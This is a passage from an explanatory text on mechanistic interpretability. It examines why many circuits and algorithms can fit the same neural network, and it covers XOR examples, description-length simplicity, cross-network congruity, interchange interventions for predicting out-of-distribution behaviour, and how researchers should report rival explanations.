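Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

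Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the effect levelled off after four gates. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. None of these changes solved the problem of multiple explanations, and neither did preferring the sparsest circuit.

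### Why there are so many

The researchers give full results for a second XOR network. One of its circuits has 24 interpretations, and comparing them shows where some of the variety comes from.

Two nodes in the first hidden layer have a high value when neither input is 1, a middle value when one input is 1, and a low value when both are. A threshold above the middle value gives the label "neither input is 1", and a threshold below it gives "the inputs are not both 1". In half of the interpretations, the first node has one of these labels and the second node has the other. In the rest, the labels are swapped. We have to choose only because each label is limited to two values. "The number of inputs that are 1" fits both nodes without a threshold.

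Other interpretations differ only in their rules. Two of them agree that one node in the second layer, P, is 1 when the inputs match, and that another, Q, is 1 when the inputs are not both 1:

| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under one interpretation, the output is 1 if P is 0. Under the other, Q must also be 1. They disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. We can create that case with an interchange intervention, by running the network on (1, 1) and replacing P with its value on (0, 1). The first rule then predicts 1 and the second predicts 0, so the result would rule out one of them. The circuit-first search kept both because it compared labels only with activations from ordinary runs.

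Differences in notation also add to the count. The researchers tested 56 formulas on this network, and four matched perfectly. One is "at least one input is 1, and they are not both 1". Another is "it is false that either both inputs are 1 or neither is". These are the same claim, and they match the same nodes with 0 and 1 swapped. A third formula computes the answer and then combines it with "at least one input is 1", which cannot change the answer in an ordinary run.

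The totals therefore overstate the number of rivals, because two descriptions are rivals only if they disagree about the result of some intervention, and many of the descriptions counted do not. But each of the four formulas matched the network in more than one place, so a perfect score on the usual tests is not evidence that a description is the only one that fits.

### Simplicity

An obvious way to choose between descriptions that pass the same tests is to prefer the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. In their view, a good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers and lets us reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that compression is not enough, since a zip file does not obviously help anyone understand its contents better.

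One way to measure simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to state a rule and list its exceptions. For the three-shape network that mistakes a pentagon followed by a square for a match, the equality algorithm mispredicts the network's answer on 9 of the 81 inputs. Specifying which nine takes about 38 bits, because there are about 2³⁸ ways to choose 9 inputs from 81. The algorithm with B2* has no exceptions, but its extra clause has to name one of nine possible pairs, which takes about 3 bits. It therefore has the shorter description. If the nine errors had been scattered at random, no short clause would have covered them, and we would have had no reason to give up the equality algorithm.

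These figures depend on the vocabulary. "The pair matches" is short only if we have a word for matching, and the network may not use the same categories we do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also asks whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a better reason to care about simplicity. A system that learns to solve a hard problem from limited examples may have to use the same regularities that let us describe the problem briefly. They cite evidence that both people and neural networks learn in ways that fit principles of compression. Their argument makes a simple description more plausible to begin with, but it hardly helps us choose between two descriptions of similar length.

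### Stability across networks

If a description fits networks trained from different starting weights, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. But when many descriptions could fit each network, it is hard to tell whether two networks share the same one.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to tell whether two networks share an interpretation without stating what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which should preserve its interpretation. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear map can convert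 one set of activations into the other.

If the networks share an interpretation, each should come out closer about half the time. Each round makes one comparison for each network. If a network is closer to its own variant in s comparisons over n rounds, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

One hundred rounds give 200 comparisons. Congruity is 0 if the network's own variant is closer in all 200, and 0.9 if it is closer in 110.

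Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its members. They then made 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

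Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. If this result holds, researchers could interpret a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. The families also differ in their training data, which could make their activations less alike even if they used the same algorithm.

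The formula also has a weakness. Suppose one network's variants are widely scattered and the other's form a tight cluster in the middle of them. The first network will usually be closer to the second than to its own variant, while the second will always be closer to its own. Then s is about n and congruity is close to 1, even though the two groups are easy to tell apart.

Even a reliable measure of stability would not be enough to choose between rival descriptions, because if ten descriptions fit one network, the same ten might fit the other. Instability doesn't refute a description either, since the two lamp networks use different steps and each has its own correct description. Vague descriptions are also the most stable, because "the network compares its inputs somehow" will still be true after any amount of retraining.

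### Coverage of the whole network

The circuit-first search deleted everything outside a circuit before testing it. This shows what the circuit can do alone, but the full network may work differently. Suppose we build two copies of the lamp network, add their outputs, and light the lamp if the total is more than 0.5. The network uses both copies, but each passes the circuit test alone, so they seem to be rival explanations. When the switches differ, the total is 2, and turning off one copy leaves the lamp lit. From a description that mentions only one copy, we would wrongly predict that turning off that copy makes the lamp go dark.

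*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that a description should account for all of a network's states, and that leaving out any component requires a causal justification. This is a sensible demand for small networks. For a language model, a complete description would probably be too long to understand, which is why researchers prune attribution graphs. They can still test what they leave out with random replacements, as in causal scrubbing.

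### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a description belongs in an explanation when it extends to cases nobody has tested. Such cases matter because we see only a small sample of what a system does, and we often want to know how further training will change it. Many tasks are also open-ended. Nobody could list every instance of summarising a text, or even define the task exactly.

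Further training can distinguish the two lamp algorithms, even though they give the same output for every input. Suppose we retrain only the output weights to make the lamp also light when both switches are up. The network that counts switches can learn this, because A − B is 1 whenever at least one switch is up. The network with the nodes "only downstairs is up" and "only upstairs is up" cannot, because both nodes are 0 whether both switches are up or both are down.

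A new input, such as a pair of arrows, has to give B2 the right value, and the recoded circuit with D1 and D2 shows that a description may not let us predict whether it will. In that circuit, B2 is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal, and the answer is a copy of D2, so the rule "answer yes if B1 and B2 agree" holds for every input, whatever D2 does. If D2 gave the wrong answer for a pair of arrows, B2 would take the value that made the rule match that wrong answer. We would need to know the answer to work out B2, so we could never use the description to predict the answer. In the hand-built equality network, by contrast, we can read B2 from the first hidden layer before the network has computed its answer.

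In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tested whether variables located inside a model help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They studied Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including choosing between two names, deciding whether a price lies in a given range, and answering multiple-choice questions. They used distributed alignment search to locate the variables on familiar inputs. They then changed the inputs in ways that should not matter but made the model less accurate, and tried to predict which of its answers were correct.

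Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, is a form of interchange intervention. For example, when the model reads a reworded sentence and answers with the first name, the researchers copy from it the pattern that should carry "first" or "second" into several familiar sentences that the model has answered correctly. If the model now chooses the first name in nearly all of them, the pattern clearly carries "first", and the original answer is probably right. If the model's choices are mixed, it probably didn't handle the reworded sentence in the usual way.

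Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence and a probe trained to predict correctness from activations at the prompt's last token. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For confidence, the table gives the best of four versions.

| Change to the inputs | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
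|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Distracting text in multiple-choice questions | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Reworded instructions | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Across the ten changes, counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods and scored highest on eight. Its advantage was less consistent on familiar inputs. On the price task, for example, the probe scored 0.96 and simulation 0.91. But when the researchers reworded the sentences in the name task, the probe's score fell from 0.82 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Many patterns predict correctness on familiar inputs, but few still do on other inputs. Those that did tended to affect the answer.

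If two patterns have a similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts whether the model answers correctly. Patterns with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but once IIA was close to 1, further increases made no difference. Some patterns in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted correctness poorly, perhaps because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

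This is good evidence that causal variables are useful beyond the inputs on which researchers found them. However, Huang and colleagues compared places to look for a variable, not algorithms, because for each task they adopted a single high-level model that earlier work had proposed and verified. Their method also predicts whether an answer is right, but not which wrong answer the model will give. It needs a reasonably complete description to start from, too. On the multiple-choice questions, which covered subjects as different as law and algebra and shared little except their format, simulation did slightly worse than confidence when the questions were familiar (0.79 against 0.81).

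To choose between algorithms, a researcher has to find inputs for which they predict different outputs and write down those predictions before running the network. New inputs can also count against a mapping that has passed every earlier test, as new names did for the eight-layer RevNet mapping on Pythia.

### One true description, several or none

Some philosophers defend explanatory pluralism, the view that several explanations can be true together because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. The hand-built equality network supports their view. When its inputs come in steps of 0.01, we can describe it exactly either with a and b, the sizes of the differences, or with B1 and B2. An engineer who plans to use finer steps needs the sizes, because they show where the network will start to fail. A psychologist comparing the network with a child may only need to know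 that it checks whether each pair matches.

Pluralism can't justify keeping both rules for P and Q. They predict different outputs after the same swap, so at most one can be right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* fixes both the question and the kind of simplification so that pluralism can't account for the explanations it finds, although some of them still differ only in notation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that a network has a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Even if they are right, several shorter descriptions could each leave out different details and still match it equally well. Researchers also cannot access the ur-explanation directly, so they still have to compare descriptions using tests.

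A sceptic could conclude that we should not attribute any one algorithm to the network if the evidence fits many. There is a precedent in physics, where evidence cannot settle the choice between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics because they assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

Joshi and colleagues point out that the hypotheses we can tell apart depend on what we can do to the system. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, so we need a magnet to tell them apart.

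All 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit imply that the first hidden layer distinguishes between no 1s, one 1 and two 1s. We can therefore attribute this distinction to the layer, although the sceptic is right that we shouldn't pick one of the 24 without further tests. This claim is more specific than saying that the network computes XOR, because it excludes the algorithm with separate detectors for "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1".

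### What to report when rivals remain

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the exact quantity they are trying to measure, the interventions their claim covers, and the set of explanations that their evidence cannot separate. It would also help if researchers listed the rival explanations they tested, with their scores, and gave a reason for preferring any of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* quotes several papers that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, which implies that there is only one. "A circuit" is more accurate unless someone has looked for others and ruled them out.

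A careful report on the XOR circuit would limit its claims to the four binary inputs and to labels that treat each node as a logic gate. It would state that the first hidden layer distinguishes inputs with no 1s, one 1 and two 1s, and that 24 sets of labels and rules fit the activations in ordinary runs. It would also specify the swap that separates the two rules for P and Q, and leave the choice between those rules open until someone has performed the swap.
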